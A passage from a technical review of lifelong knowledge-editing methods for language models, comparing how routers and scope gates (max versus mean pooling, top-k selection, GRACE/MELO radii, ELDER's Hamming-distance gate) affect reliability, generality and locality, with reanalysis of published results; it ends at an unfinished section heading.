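Routing on the whole input worked worst in the MEMoE test and best in the LEMoE test, possibly in part because the two methods use the input differently. MEMoE joined the sentence vector to each token's vector, so different words in one question could still go to different experts, while LEMoE makes one routing decision for the whole question. The rest of the router also matters, as the last row shows. Named entities gave a reliability of 0.80 with LEMoE's router and 0.72 with MEMoE's, a bigger gap than the one between named entities and the whole input.

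The routers in MEMoE and LEMoE also have different tasks. MEMoE trains the router and all the experts together on a batch of edits, and any division of the edits works as long as paraphrases are routed like their originals. In LEMoE, an edit is stored in whichever expert was being trained when it arrived, so the router has to recover the group the edit came in. Wang and Li form those groups by clustering the edits by their averaged token embeddings, which are close to the whole-input signal. The name "Barbara Legrand" is much less useful for determining whether her edit was grouped with other questions about football positions. This explanation is plausible but untested, since Wang and Li did not repeat the comparison of signals with the edits in random order.

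The difference between 0.82 and 0.80 is also small, at 20 edits in 1,000. In the same paper, changing only the order of the edits moved an older design's reliability by more than 20 points. It is safer to conclude that names and whole questions work about equally well in LEMoE, and that both work better than single tokens. Both tests used only short questions, so they don't show how the signals would behave on a long document.

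### Maximum and mean in three places

"Maximum" and "mean" can refer to three separate choices in a router, and an editor may use a maximum for one choice and a mean for another.

A router can pool an input's tokens with a maximum, which depends only on the best-matching token, or a mean, which weights every token equally. LEMoE takes a mean over all tokens, and MEMoE over the named entities only. Neither paper tests a maximum over tokens.

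Another choice is how to combine the experts. Top-1 selection is the maximum rule, which uses only the highest-scoring expert. A plain mean gives each of $n$ experts a share of $1/n$. Two other rules fall between these. A weighted mean uses all the experts but gives more weight to those with higher scores, and top-k selection with $k$ above 1 takes a weighted mean of only the $k$ highest-scoring experts.

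The router also needs a way to compare an input with the edits stored in each expert. If it uses the maximum similarity, only the closest stored edit counts, as in MELO, which applies the LoRA block of the nearest stored prompt. If it uses the mean, it compares the input with the average of the expert's stored edits, which works well when those edits resemble each other. But if one expert stores edits about a footballer's position and a software engineer's employer, their average may resemble neither, and a paraphrase of either could be closer to another expert's average.

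A mean has a weakness that grows with the number of things averaged. Suppose one expert matches an input with a score of 0.9 and all the others score 0.1:

| | 4 experts | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean score | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Best expert's share after a softmax over all experts | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The match is equally good in both columns, but the mean score falls by more than half. If edits took effect only above a mean score of 0.25, this one would take effect with five experts but not with six. The last row shows that top-1 selection doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. MEMoE's equation applies the softmax before the selection, so the selected expert keeps the share it had among all the experts. Training can counteract this by pushing the scores further apart. With scores of 9 and 1 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the selected expert's share would be above 0.99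 even among 20 experts.

The same arithmetic applies to tokens. If an article of 500 words names Watts Humphrey once, and his name scores 0.9 while every other word scores 0.1, the mean is about 0.10 and the maximum is still 0.9. A router that relies on the mean would probably miss the mention. One that relies on the maximum would apply the edit, even if the user only wanted a summary that has nothing to do with Humphrey's employer. (LEMoE averages vectors and scores the result with a trained network, so its scores need not fall in quite this way.)

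In theory, a mean tends to miss edits, while a maximum tends to apply them where they don't belong, because one false match is enough. If each expert had an independent 1 per cent chance of matching an unrelated prompt by accident, at least one of four experts would do so about 4 per cent of the time, and at least one of 20 about 18 per cent of the time. Trained routers may behave differently from either calculation.

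### One expert, two, or all of them

Wang and Li compared top-1, top-2 and top-3 selection in MEMoE with soft merging, in which every expert contributes according to its share. Top-1 performed best in their chart, and routing became less consistent as $k$ rose. They argue that when more experts are involved, a paraphrase is less likely to be treated the same way as the original question. They add that top-1 is best regardless of the number of experts or the layer.

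Their own detailed results contradict this last claim. They give generality for both top-1 and top-2 at 26 combinations of layer and expert count, and top-2 is higher in 19 of them. Its average advantage is about 2.6 points. Some of the combinations are:

| Layer | Experts | Generality, top-1 | Generality, top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 86.36 | 86.98 |
| 12 | 3 | 75.45 | 85.15 |
| 16 | 4 | 90.30 | 86.98 |
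| 16 | 5 | 83.64 | 87.88 |
| 20 | 4 | 70.30 | 82.38 |
| 20 | 5 | 68.48 | 83.94 |

Top-1 has the highest score of all, 90.30, at layer 16 with four experts, the setting Wang and Li use in their main experiments. Someone who can search for the best layer and expert count might reasonably choose top-1. Without that search, top-2 would usually have been the better choice, and it avoided the worst results. Its advantage also depends on the number of experts. With five experts, top-2 scored higher in all six comparisons. With two, it scored higher in only three of seven, but in that case top-2 keeps both experts, so there is no selection.

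Some of these pairs may not be fair comparisons, because the two runs at layer 20 with four experts seem to have used different numbers of prompts. One score, 70.30 per cent, fits 232 correct answers out of 330, and the other, 82.38 per cent, fits 519 out of 630, but neither score fits the other's total. With five experts, however, both scores fit 330 prompts, and top-2 leads by 15 points.

These results do not establish which rule is more specific, because locality was close to its ceiling in every row, between 98.65 and 100.

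A lesser-known experiment in the LEMoE paper left more room. Wang and Li replaced the full-sized experts with LoRA adapters and made edits in batches of 30. These are the results with ten adapters of rank 2,048, comparing top-1 with a version that keeps all ten active and weights them by their softmax shares:

| Layer | Rule | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Top-1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
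| 16 | All ten | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 18 | Top-1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 18 | All ten | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Top-1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 20 | All ten | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Locality was higher with all ten adapters active at each of these layers, the opposite of what one would expect if using fewer experts reduced interference. One possible reason is that top-1 selection leaves each adapter with only about three of the 30 edits to learn from. An unrelated question would then get the full effect of one badly trained adapter, whereas the errors of ten adapters may partly cancel out. Wang and Li don't examine this explanation.

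The experiment is too small to be strong evidence. Its reliability scores differ by multiples of one thirtieth, so each row probably comes from a single batch, and a batch contains few outside prompts. The adapters also have an unusually high rank for LoRA: 2,048, or half the shorter side of LLaMA2-7B's feed-forward matrices. Still, a weighted mean over all experts preserved more unedited answers than the maximum did, which is a reason not to assume that top-1 is the more specific rule.

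### Picking one memory or merging several

A model can also average the experts' weights once, in advance, and then handle each input without choosing between experts. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this against picking a single memory for each input.

WISE copies the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, $W_{proj}$ in the earlier notation, and makes all edits in the copy $W'$. The copy is the side memory, and the original is the main memory. To choose between them, WISE measures how differently the two respond to an input:

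$$\Delta(x)=\|(W'-W_{proj})\,a(x)\|_2$$

The vector $a(x)$ is what the first half of the feed-forward layer passes to the matrix. If the edits have barely changed the layer's response to $x$, the score is close to zero. During editing, an additional loss pushes the score above one bound for edited prompts and below another for unrelated prompts, and keeps a gap between the two groups' scores. At inference, the model uses the side memory if the score is higher than the lowest score recorded for any edit.

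The additional loss makes the scores useful for routing. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, it raised locality from 0.72 to 1.00, but lowered reliability from 0.84 to 0.77 and generality from 0.79 to 0.72. Locality also depended on which layer held the side memory. It was 1.00 at layer 26, but Wang and colleagues got values as low as 0.096 in the first or last layers, which they interpret as a failure to recognise which inputs the edits cover.

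A side memory can hold only a limited number of edits, so WISE has two ways to use several. WISE-Retrieve keeps them separate and uses the one with the highest score (a maximum rule). WISE-Merge combines them into one. It divides the edits into shards and trains a separate copy of the matrix on each, letting each copy change only a random part of its weights. It then merges the changes with TIES, which drops the smallest changes, chooses whether each weight should go up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction.

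After 3,000 ZsRE edits, the average of reliability, generality and locality was 0.73 for WISE-Retrieve and 0.71 for WISE-Merge. Locality was 1.00 for both, so they differed only on the edits and their paraphrases. Wang and colleagues also calculated that WISE-Retrieve would average 0.82 if it always picked the right memory. Choosing the wrong memory therefore lowered the average by 0.09, far more than the 0.02 difference between the two designs. Since locality was already perfect, that is a loss of roughly 0.13 each in reliability and generality. Even with perfect choices, reliability would be only 0.75, so a quarter of the edits would still fail for reasons that better routing among the memories would not fix.

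Merging slowed the model by a constant 3 per cent or so, while the slowdown from retrieving grew with the number of edits and reached about 7 per cent after 3,000. Both versions' perfect locality was measured on ZsRE edits, so it is weak evidence of specificity.

### Filtering first, then weighting

A router can also use a hard selection to remove clearly irrelevant experts and a weighted mean to combine the rest. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in LiveEdit, an editor for models that answer questions about images. LiveEdit gives every edit its own expert of rank 4, so after 1,000 edits the router has 1,000 experts and must ignore nearly all of them.

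In the first stage, a trained network uses the question to pick out the relevant features of the image and compares them with the features stored for each edit. An expert passes this stage only if its edit matches the input better than a trained reference vector does. The reference acts as a threshold that adjusts to each question, so any number of experts can pass, including none.

The second stage compares the wording. If $s_i$ is the similarity between the text of the question and the text of edit $i$, that edit's expert gets the weight

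$$w_i=\sigma(s_i)\cdot\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)}$$

where the sum runs over the surviving experts and the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The softmax on the right shares out the influence among the survivors. On its own it would always share out a total of exactly 1, even if none of them had anything to do with the question. The sigmoid prevents this. If two experts survive and both have a similarity of −4, the softmax gives each 0.5, but the sigmoid cuts this to about 0.009. If their similarities are 4 and −4, the first gets 0.98 and the second almost nothing. The sigmoid alone would not be enough either, because the weights of several good matches could add up to far more than 1 and distort the model's output.

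Chen and colleagues removed parts of this design one at a time and tested the effect with 1,000 edits to BLIP2-OPT, which has 2.7 billion parameters. In the table, "text locality" covers unrelated questions without an image, "image locality" covers unrelated questions with an image, and "generality" covers reworded questions.

| Version | Reliability | Generality | Text locality | Image locality |
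|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LiveEdit | 94.42 | 91.98 | 100.0 | 97.38 |
| Plain mean of the surviving experts | 88.92 | 81.49 | 100.0 | 75.66 |
| No training loss for the sigmoid part | 87.93 | 83.77 | 100.0 | 76.93 |
| No training loss for the softmax part | 89.21 | 85.46 | 100.0 | 91.69 |
| Image filter ignores the question | 93.60 | 88.50 | 100.0 | 84.77 |

The plain mean lowered image locality by almost 22 points. It gave experts that passed the image filter but concerned a different question the same weight as the others. Removing only the loss that trains the sigmoid lowered image locality nearly as much, which suggests that the important ability is to give all the experts a low weight at once. A softmax, a plain mean and a top-1 rule that gives the top expert its full weight can't do that. Text locality was 100 in every version, so a test that used only text would have missed the effect.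 The score presumably stayed at 100 because a question without an image gives the first stage nothing to match.

This is good evidence that a weighted mean makes edits more specific than a plain mean does, at least after a filter of this kind, but it does not show how either compares with a maximum. None of the papers on MEMoE, LEMoE, WISE and LiveEdit compares a maximum with a plain mean in an otherwise identical editor and reports how much unedited behaviour is preserved. The closest comparison is the small LoRA experiment above, which used a weighted mean.

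The supplement to *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* has an example in which a simple maximum would fail. The question is "What is the color of the metal object in the picture?" Three stored edits come close:

- The best match by image concerns what the metal object is used for, which is extinguishing fires.
- The second-best match by image is about the colour of the equipment, which is red.
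- The third concerns the colour of a metal object, which is silver, but its image is a poorer match.

A router that took the maximum over image similarity would choose the edit about extinguishing fires, which answers a different question. A router that took the maximum over text similarity would choose the silver edit, because its wording is the closest. LiveEdit's filter removes the silver edit, and its weighting then gives the edit about fires a weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.40 for the edit about the red equipment. Taking the maximum after both comparisons would also have worked here, so the example supports using both images and text more than it supports averaging.

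LEMoE's perfect locality score of 1.00 on ZsRE did not carry over to harder material in Chen and colleagues' comparison of editors. They adapted LEMoE to LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter model that handles images. After one edit, LEMoE scored 99.28 for text locality and 96.98 for image locality. After 1,000 edits, its scores were 71.45 and 46.23, compared with 100.0 and 96.43 for LiveEdit. LEMoE was designed for text, and its own developers might have adapted it better.

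### Routing among adapters for whole tasks

Related work outside editing uses libraries of LoRA adapters, each trained for a whole task such as translation. There the evidence favours combining several adapters. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) introduces LORAUTER, a router that compares a query with tasks instead of directly with adapters. LORAUTER represents each task by the mean embedding of a few sample queries, and finds the adapter that does best on a small set of test questions for that task. For a new query, it selects the k most similar tasks (top-k selection) and combines the outputs of their adapters in a mean weighted by similarity.

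The test used 48 tasks, each with its own adapter. Each score is a percentage of what the task's own adapter achieved. Removing a task and its adapter from the library simulated an unfamiliar task. On LLaMA 2 with seven billion parameters, the single best remaining adapter then scored 81.8%, and a combination of three scored 88.4%. With 13 billion parameters, the scores were 78.3% and 86.8%.

Weighting helped most when the right adapter was available. On the smaller model, weighted combinations of three adapters scored 101.2 on familiar tasks, compared with 96.7 for an equal mean. On unfamiliar tasks, the equal mean scored slightly higher than weighting on the smaller model (89.9 against 88.4) and slightly lower on the larger one (86.3 against 86.8). This is probably because, when the library has no adapter for a task, the router has little basis for weighting one of the three much more than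 the others.

The method still scored 85.7 on unfamiliar tasks when 1,567 public adapters replaced the 48 purpose-built ones. Dhasade and colleagues point out that earlier routers either needed the adapters' training data or had to compare every query with every adapter, in some cases at every layer.

These results are limited evidence about targeted edits, because they measure how well the model performs a task and not whether its other answers stay the same. The adapters also hold a different kind of knowledge. An adapter trained to translate into French may well help with Spanish, so when no adapter fits exactly, a mixture of the nearest three is a sensible guess. But an edit to Barbara Legrand's position on the field doesn't help with a question about another footballer. When no stored edit fits a question, mixing the nearest three can only do harm, so the router should leave the original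 model's answer unchanged.

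## Deciding whether any added module should act

To leave the original model's answer unchanged, an editor must choose none of the experts. Neither top-1 selection nor a softmax can do this by itself, so the editor also needs a scope gate.

If a gate opens for a question outside the edits' scope, an added module may change an answer that should have stayed the same, which lowers locality. Generality falls when the gate stays shut for a paraphrase of an edited question, because the model then gives the old answer.

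### GRACE: a radius around each edit

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, built the gate that several later editors adapted. GRACE picks one layer of the model and keeps a table beside it, called a codebook. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model read the edited prompt. The value is a vector that takes the place of the layer's output, and GRACE trains it for 100 steps so that the model gives the new answer. For a new input with hidden state $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_{i^*}$ and compares the distance with that key's radius:

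$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}v_{i^*} & \text{if } d(h,k_{i^*})<\epsilon_{i^*}\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the original layer, so the layer's output is unchanged for any input outside the radius. In GPT-style models, the value replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

The radii change as edits arrive. Suppose new entries start with a radius of 1 and the nearest existing entry also has a radius of 1. An edit 2.5 away is far enough to get its own entry. If it is 1.5 away and has the same answer as the existing entry, GRACE widens the existing radius to 2 without adding an entry. If it is 1.5 away and has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between them. Sharing entries let GRACE store 1,000 ZsRE edits under 137 keys. It needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 corrections to biographies, where almost every new answer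 was a different sentence.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also tested a version of GRACE that replaced the search with soft attention, which always uses a mix of memory entries weighted by similarity. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to T5-Small (60 million parameters), this version had an F1 score of 0.25 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.69 for GRACE and 0.72 for the unedited model. It also scored far lower than GRACE on the edits (0.27 against 0.96). Because this version removed both the gate and the one-entry rule, the test doesn't show which mattered more.

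On larger models, GRACE's gate tends to stay shut too often. On LLaMA-2-7B with ZsRE, Wang and colleagues measured a generality of 0.36 after a single edit and 0.08 after 1,000, with locality at 1.00 both times. Yu and colleagues reported a generality of 0.94 on T5-Small. Results on CounterFact conflict even for the same model. After 1,000 edits to LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues measured a generality of 63.35 per cent, while Wang and Li measured only 1.03 per cent. Different starting radii could produce such a gap, because a radius that covers most paraphrases in one set-up may cover almost none in another.

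### MELO: clusters of edits and blocks of LoRA

MELO keeps the idea of a radius but stores the edits in LoRA weights instead of replacement vectors. Each adapted layer has one pair of LoRA matrices, $B$ and $A$, which MELO divides into blocks. With a block rank of $p$, batch number $t$ trains only these parts:

$$B_t = B[:,\,(t-1)p:tp], \qquad A_t = A[(t-1)p:tp,\,:]$$

With $p=2$, the first batch trains the first two columns of $B$ and the first two rows of $A$, the second batch trains the next two of each, and so on. No two batches train the same parameters, so each block works like a separate rank-2 adapter. Yu and colleagues trained 100 edits per block, so 1,000 edits need ten blocks. For T5-Small, with four adapted matrices, ten blocks contain 122,880 parameters.

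The gate is an index of past edits. The key for each edit is the last hidden state at a chosen layer, which must come before the adapted layers so that MELO can pick a block before any block acts. The index groups keys into clusters, each with an answer, a centre (the average of its keys) and a radius. Write $d$ for the distance from a new edit's key to the nearest centre, $R$ for that cluster's radius and $R_{init}$ for the starting radius. MELO then applies one of three rules:

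- Add: if $d$ is greater than $R+R_{init}$, the edit starts a new cluster with radius $R_{init}$.
- Expand: if $d$ is between $R$ and $R+R_{init}$ and the cluster has the same answer, the radius grows to $d$ and the edit joins the cluster.
- Conflict: if $d$ is in the same range but the answers differ, the old cluster shrinks and the edit starts its own cluster with radius $d/2$. MELO removes from the index any earlier edits that the shrunken cluster no longer covers.

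Suppose there is one cluster with the starting radius, which is 75 on T5-Small. An edit 160 units from its centre starts a second cluster. An edit 100 units away widens the first cluster's radius to 100 if it has the same answer, and starts a new cluster of radius 50 if it has a different one. Starting this new cluster can remove an old edit from the index, leaving its weights in the LoRA block with no key that points to them.

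At inference, MELO finds the cluster with the nearest centre. If the input is inside that cluster's radius, MELO uses the block indicated by the closest key in the cluster. If the input is outside, MELO loads matrices of zeros, and the layer's output is $W_0x+0$. MELO checks only the nearest cluster, so an input 50 units from the centre of a cluster with a radius of 40 gets the original model's answer, even if it is also 60 units from the centre of a cluster with a radius of 100.

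Hartvigsen and colleagues report how the unedited models scored, which makes MELO's locality figures easier to read. Yu and colleagues print the same GRACE results as the GRACE paper, so the two papers probably started from the same models:

| Data outside the edits | Unedited | GRACE | MELO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court documents, BERT (accuracy) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions, T5-Small (F1) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
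| Web text, GPT2-XL (perplexity) | 15.98 | 15.84 | 17.45 |

MELO scored 0.72 on Natural Questions, matching the unedited model. The court documents were harder for both editors, and GRACE lost 18 points there. This is probably because the edited and unedited documents are all US Supreme Court texts, so many unedited ones resemble an edit closely enough to open the gate. The questions in ZsRE and Natural Questions have much less in common.

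### What decides MELO's locality

Yu and colleagues varied the rank of the blocks on T5-Small and T5-Large. Higher ranks generally improved reliability and generality, especially on T5-Small, but didn't change locality. They argue that block size cannot affect the outside questions because no block acts on them.

Changing the layer that supplies the keys had the opposite effect. They took keys from layers 0, 2 and 4 of T5-Small, and reliability varied only slightly, but locality dropped sharply with keys from layer 0. They attribute this to early layers responding to surface patterns in a sentence, while later layers carry more of its meaning. At layer 0, the last token has also taken in little of the rest of the question, so the keys for unrelated questions may be close together. The radius could have contributed too, because a value that suits layer 4 may cover far too much at layer 0.

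The two tests suggest that MELO's locality depends on how well the gate separates inputs and hardly at all on the capacity of the modules it activates. Capacity would matter more for inputs that the gate wrongly lets through, since a larger module could then do more damage.

Choosing the radius involves a trade-off. In tests with 3,000 edits, Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a small starting radius best preserved the model's original performance, while a larger one helped edits carry over to unseen rewordings. Yu and colleagues tried starting radii of 50, 75 and 100 in MELO. Larger radii produced fewer clusters, which reduces the computation needed to search them, but also caused more conflicts and therefore more forgotten edits. Engineers also have to choose the radius separately for each model. Yu and colleagues used 75 for T5-Small, 10 for T5-Large and 1 for GPT2-XL.

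Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, point to another weakness in MELO. A cluster's centre is the average of its keys, so it moves whenever an edit joins. An old prompt can then end up closer to a different cluster's centre, and because MELO searches only the nearest cluster, it misses the prompt's own key. On the court documents, they found that with more updates to the centres, MELO more often retrieved a different block from the one that had learned the edit, and accuracy fell on both edited and unedited documents. However, they varied the number of updates by changing the cluster radius, which also changes how often the gate opens and how many edits conflict, so the moving centres may not be the whole cause.

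SoLA, Luo and colleagues' own editor, gives each edit a separate LoRA adapter and freezes both the adapter and its key after training. An adapter acts only if the input is within 0.01 of the nearest key. SoLA runs this test at the first edited layer and applies the result to all the edited layers. Deleting a key removes its edit. In their example, an edit changed the answer to "What constellation has Nu Cancri?" from Hydra to Cancer, and deleting the key brought Hydra back. Luo and colleagues describe SoLA as the first reversible editing method, but Hartvigsen and colleagues had already pointed out that users could easily undo GRACE's edits.

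The threshold of 0.01 should rarely let the gate open by mistake, but it could also keep the gate shut for paraphrases, for which Luo and colleagues give no separate score. Their tests on unedited data are also hard to interpret as evidence of specificity. On LLaMA-3-8B after edits from the UniEdit dataset, perplexity on unedited data was 244 for GRACE, 173 for ELDER, 153 for MELO and 144 for SoLA. They treat the lowest figure as the best, but a gate that stays shut leaves perplexity unchanged, so at most one of these four editors can have left the model unchanged. Without the unedited model's perplexity, we can't tell which editor came closest to doing so.

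### ELDER: which adapters the router picks

Li and colleagues object to hand-set boundaries because two nearly identical questions can fall on opposite sides of one and be treated entirely differently. In ELDER, a trained router spreads each edit over a combination of shared adapters, and a gate then checks whether an input's combination resembles one used for an edit.

ELDER adapts six layers, with four rank-8 LoRA adapters in each. The router in a layer takes the hidden state $x$ of the input's last token and computes a share for each adapter:

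$$s(x)=\text{softmax}(W_rx)$$

It keeps the two adapters with the highest shares, a set written $\mathcal{T}$, and adds their weighted sum to the frozen matrix:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}s_i(x)\,B_iA_i$$

Li and colleagues use the same two adapters and the same pair of weights for every token in the input, because they want to treat a question as one piece of knowledge. They don't rescale the weights after selecting the adapters, so if the two highest are 0.45 and 0.25, their total is 0.70.

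Left to itself, the router might send an edit and its paraphrase to different adapters. Li and colleagues therefore assign each edit a random combination in advance, two adapters in each of the six layers. Edits with the same answer get the same combination, and those with different answers get different ones. During training, a guided loss rewards the router for giving high shares to the assigned adapters:

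$$L_{guide}=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{A}}-\log s_{i,j}, \qquad L_{total}=L_{model}+0.01\,L_{guide}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the assigned combination and $s_{i,j}$ is the share of adapter $j$ in layer $i$. The guided loss is lowest when both assigned adapters in a layer have a share of 0.5, so it pushes ELDER towards averaging those two adapters equally and switching off the other two.

On GPT2-XL with ZsRE, generality was 96.08 with the guided loss and 92.49 without it. It fell to 74.26 when Li and colleagues substituted a load-balancing loss, which spreads inputs evenly over the adapters. The order was the same on LLaMA2-7B and on CounterFact. They attribute the poor result for load balancing to ELDER's batches of four examples, which are too small to give a good estimate of how the adapters are used overall. MEMoE also uses a load-balancing loss, but it trains on larger groups of edits and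 routes tokens separately, so the result may not apply to it. Li and colleagues compared the losses only on generality, so we don't know whether the guided loss also helps the gate recognise unrelated inputs.

### The arithmetic of ELDER's gate

The gate turns each combination into a code of 24 ones and zeros, with a one for every selected adapter. If a layer selects adapters 1 and 2, its part of the code is 1100. If it selects 1 and 3, that part is 1010. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of places where they differ, which is two in this example.

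Before the input reaches the first adapted layer, all six routers process its hidden state, and ELDER compares the resulting code with the stored codes of all past edits. If the nearest stored code is less than 12 away, the adapters act. Otherwise, the original model handles the input. Li and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 and chose between them by general-task scores. They also report those scores as evidence that ELDER preserves the model's abilities, so the evidence is somewhat biased in ELDER's favour.

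A calculation that is not in their paper shows how much this gate depends on training. There are six ways to choose two of the four adapters in each layer, so six layers give $6^6 = 46{,}656$ possible codes. For any pair of adapters in one layer, one of the six possible pairs is identical to it (distance 0), four share one adapter with it (distance 2), and one shares neither (distance 4). Two random codes therefore differ by an average of 2 per layer, or 12 over six layers, which is exactly the threshold. About 36 per cent of random pairs of codes are closer than that.

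The gate opens if any stored edit is close enough, so each new edit makes it more likely to open. With ten random stored codes, a random code would be within the threshold of at least one about 99 per cent of the time. With 25, on average fewer than one of the 46,656 possible codes would be too far from all of them to open the gate. After a hundred edits with different answers, the gate would almost certainly open for every possible input.

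Deferring to the original model can therefore work only if codes are far from random. Unrelated inputs must get unusual combinations, and the edits' codes must leave those combinations free. The guided loss doesn't encourage this, because it covers only edits and teaches them random combinations, which should spread their codes over the whole range. WISE, by contrast, also trains its gate on unrelated prompts.

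Li and colleagues have some evidence that the codes differ. They plotted the codes for five groups of edits and paraphrases together with those for 20 unrelated prompts from Natural Questions, which formed a separate region. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two without preserving distances, so it cannot show whether those prompts were at least 12 away from every one of 1,000 edits. Li and colleagues don't report the share of general-task prompts that the gate sent to the original model, which would settle the question.

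The shifts in ELDER's general-task scores suggest that its gate activates the adapters for some general-task prompts. Most of the shifts were small, so either the gate kept the adapters off for most of these prompts, or the adapters acted on many of them and did little harm.

ELDER's results on the edits themselves are much clearer. The table gives reliability and then generality, in per cent, after 1,000 sequential edits:

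| | GPT2-XL, ZsRE | LLaMA2-7B, ZsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact | LLaMA2-7B, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 96.80 / 0.00 | 89.48 / 0.46 | 88.90 / 76.05 | 77.70 / 63.35 |
| MELO | 70.81 / 66.41 | 64.57 / 42.93 | 65.80 / 49.20 | 51.39 / 35.71 |
| ELDER | 97.47 / 96.08 | 93.96 / 90.21 | 94.65 / 91.26 | 95.07 / 90.79 |

ELDER's score drops by at most about four points from the edited prompts to their paraphrases. A gate that opens easily would help keep this drop small, since it would rarely stay closed for a paraphrase. High generality with stable general-task scores is still a good result, but it doesn't prove that the gate can distinguish edit-related inputs from unrelated ones.

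MELO scored far lower in Li and colleagues' test than in Yu and colleagues' test on ZsRE with T5-Small, where it scored 0.98 on edited questions and 0.97 on paraphrases. Li and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B, which is more than 100 times the size of T5-Small. They counted only whole answers, whereas Yu and colleagues used F1, which gives partial credit. Li and colleagues also had to adapt MELO to LLaMA2-7B themselves, and a badly chosen radius could have lowered its scores.

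The low reliability is more surprising than the low generality, because an edited prompt produces the same key every time and the search should find it at a distance of zero. If more than a third of the edits still failed on LLaMA2-7B, either the blocks never learned them properly or conflicts and moving centres kept the search from reaching them. Luo and colleagues found no such failure on LLaMA-3-8B, where MELO had a perplexity of 1.00 on the edited data, the best possible score. But computing perplexity, like teacher forcing, gives the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer, which makes the test easier.

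### Training the gate directly

A small network can also learn the boundary from examples, with no radius and no stored codes. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) describes a recent gate of this kind. It reads the hidden state $h$ and produces a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\sigma\big(W_{2}\,\text{SiLU}(\text{Norm}(W_{1}h))\big)$$

SiLU is a smooth activation function, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The gate value $g$ is 1 if the score is above a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The layer's output becomes $h+g\,v_{edit}$, where $v_{edit}$ is the change that implements the edit. When $g$ is 0, the module adds nothing to the output, as in MELO.

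The step from score to gate value makes training difficult because a tiny change in the score usually leaves $g$ unchanged at 0 or 1, so the gradient of the model's error doesn't indicate which way to move the score. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* uses the straight-through estimator, a standard remedy that keeps the hard step when computing the output but ignores it when computing the gradient.

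The score also lets the gate respond to the hidden state at each position, so no one has to pick editing positions by hand. This could help when a long article mentions an edited subject once, since a gate that reads only the last token might miss the mention. However, a trained boundary is reliable only for inputs like those in its training data. A small network can give an unfamiliar input a high score, whereas a distance gate rejects any input far from every stored edit.

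### Does a bypass guarantee locality?

MEMoE has no scope gate, yet its locality scores are close to 100. Based on tests with different layers and numbers of experts, Wang and Li conclude that reliability and locality are "inherently guaranteed" by the bypass structure. They reason that freezing the original weights keeps the original knowledge intact.

A model's outputs can change even when its original weights are frozen. MEMoE always adds some expert's output, multiplied by the constant $\lambda$, even when the question is unrelated to any edit, and its structure doesn't force that output to be zero or small. Large enough expert weights $W_e$ would change any answer that depends on this layer.

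Adding a bypass over frozen weights does not guarantee locality. Wang and Li's LoRA baseline is such a bypass, and its locality was close to zero after 1,000 sequential edits. MEMoE did not always score 100 on locality, and its scores on general tasks fluctuated as the batches grew, although less than those of MEMIT and MEND.

Something other than the structure must therefore explain the high scores. One candidate is that the experts' outputs are small for unrelated inputs. Suppose an expert starts at zero and plain gradient descent trains it with a learning rate of $\eta$. Each training step adds a term that depends on an input vector $x_i$ and an error signal $\delta_i$, so the expert's output for a new input $x'$ is

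$$W_ex'=-\eta\sum_i\delta_i\,(x_i\cdot x')$$

The product $x_i\cdot x'$ measures how much the new input overlaps with a training input. The expert adds nothing when there is no overlap and only a little when the overlap is small, which may not be enough to change the model's top answer. This partly protects unrelated questions, but it protects questions about neighbouring subjects much less, because their vectors are likely to resemble those of the edit.

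The same argument applies at least roughly to LoRA, so training strength must matter too. Wang and Li trained their LoRA baseline with a learning rate of 0.001 and multiplied its output by $\alpha/r = 32/8 = 4$. MEMoE's learning rate was 0.0002, and its experts sit in a single layer. These settings could account for part of the difference in locality, although nobody has tested them separately. Wang and Li write in the LEMoE paper that $\lambda$ is usually 1, so a small $\lambda$, which would have the same effect, is probably not the reason.

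The router probably doesn't explain MEMoE's high locality. When Wang and Li used only one expert, which left nothing to route, locality was still at least 99.24 at every layer they tried. The locality test probably contributes more, because it doesn't measure small shifts in probability and uses easy questions outside the scope of the edit.

Two measurements would help show whether locality comes from the editor's structure or from small expert outputs. Researchers could compare the size of the experts' output with that of the original layer on unrelated and neighbouring prompts, and they could raise $\lambda$ step by step until answers start to change. If locality came from small outputs, it would fall as $\lambda$ grew, probably first for neighbouring subjects. If it came from the structure, it would survive any value of $\lambda$, as it would with a closed gate, which keeps the experts'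 contribution at zero however large $\lambda$ is.

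## How the number of experts affects specificity

MEMoE with a single expert left nearly all answers unrelated to its edits unchanged, so adding experts could hardly improve its locality. More experts might still reduce locality or change how well the edits hold. Published results differ, partly because "the number of experts" can mean four different things.

### Four counts

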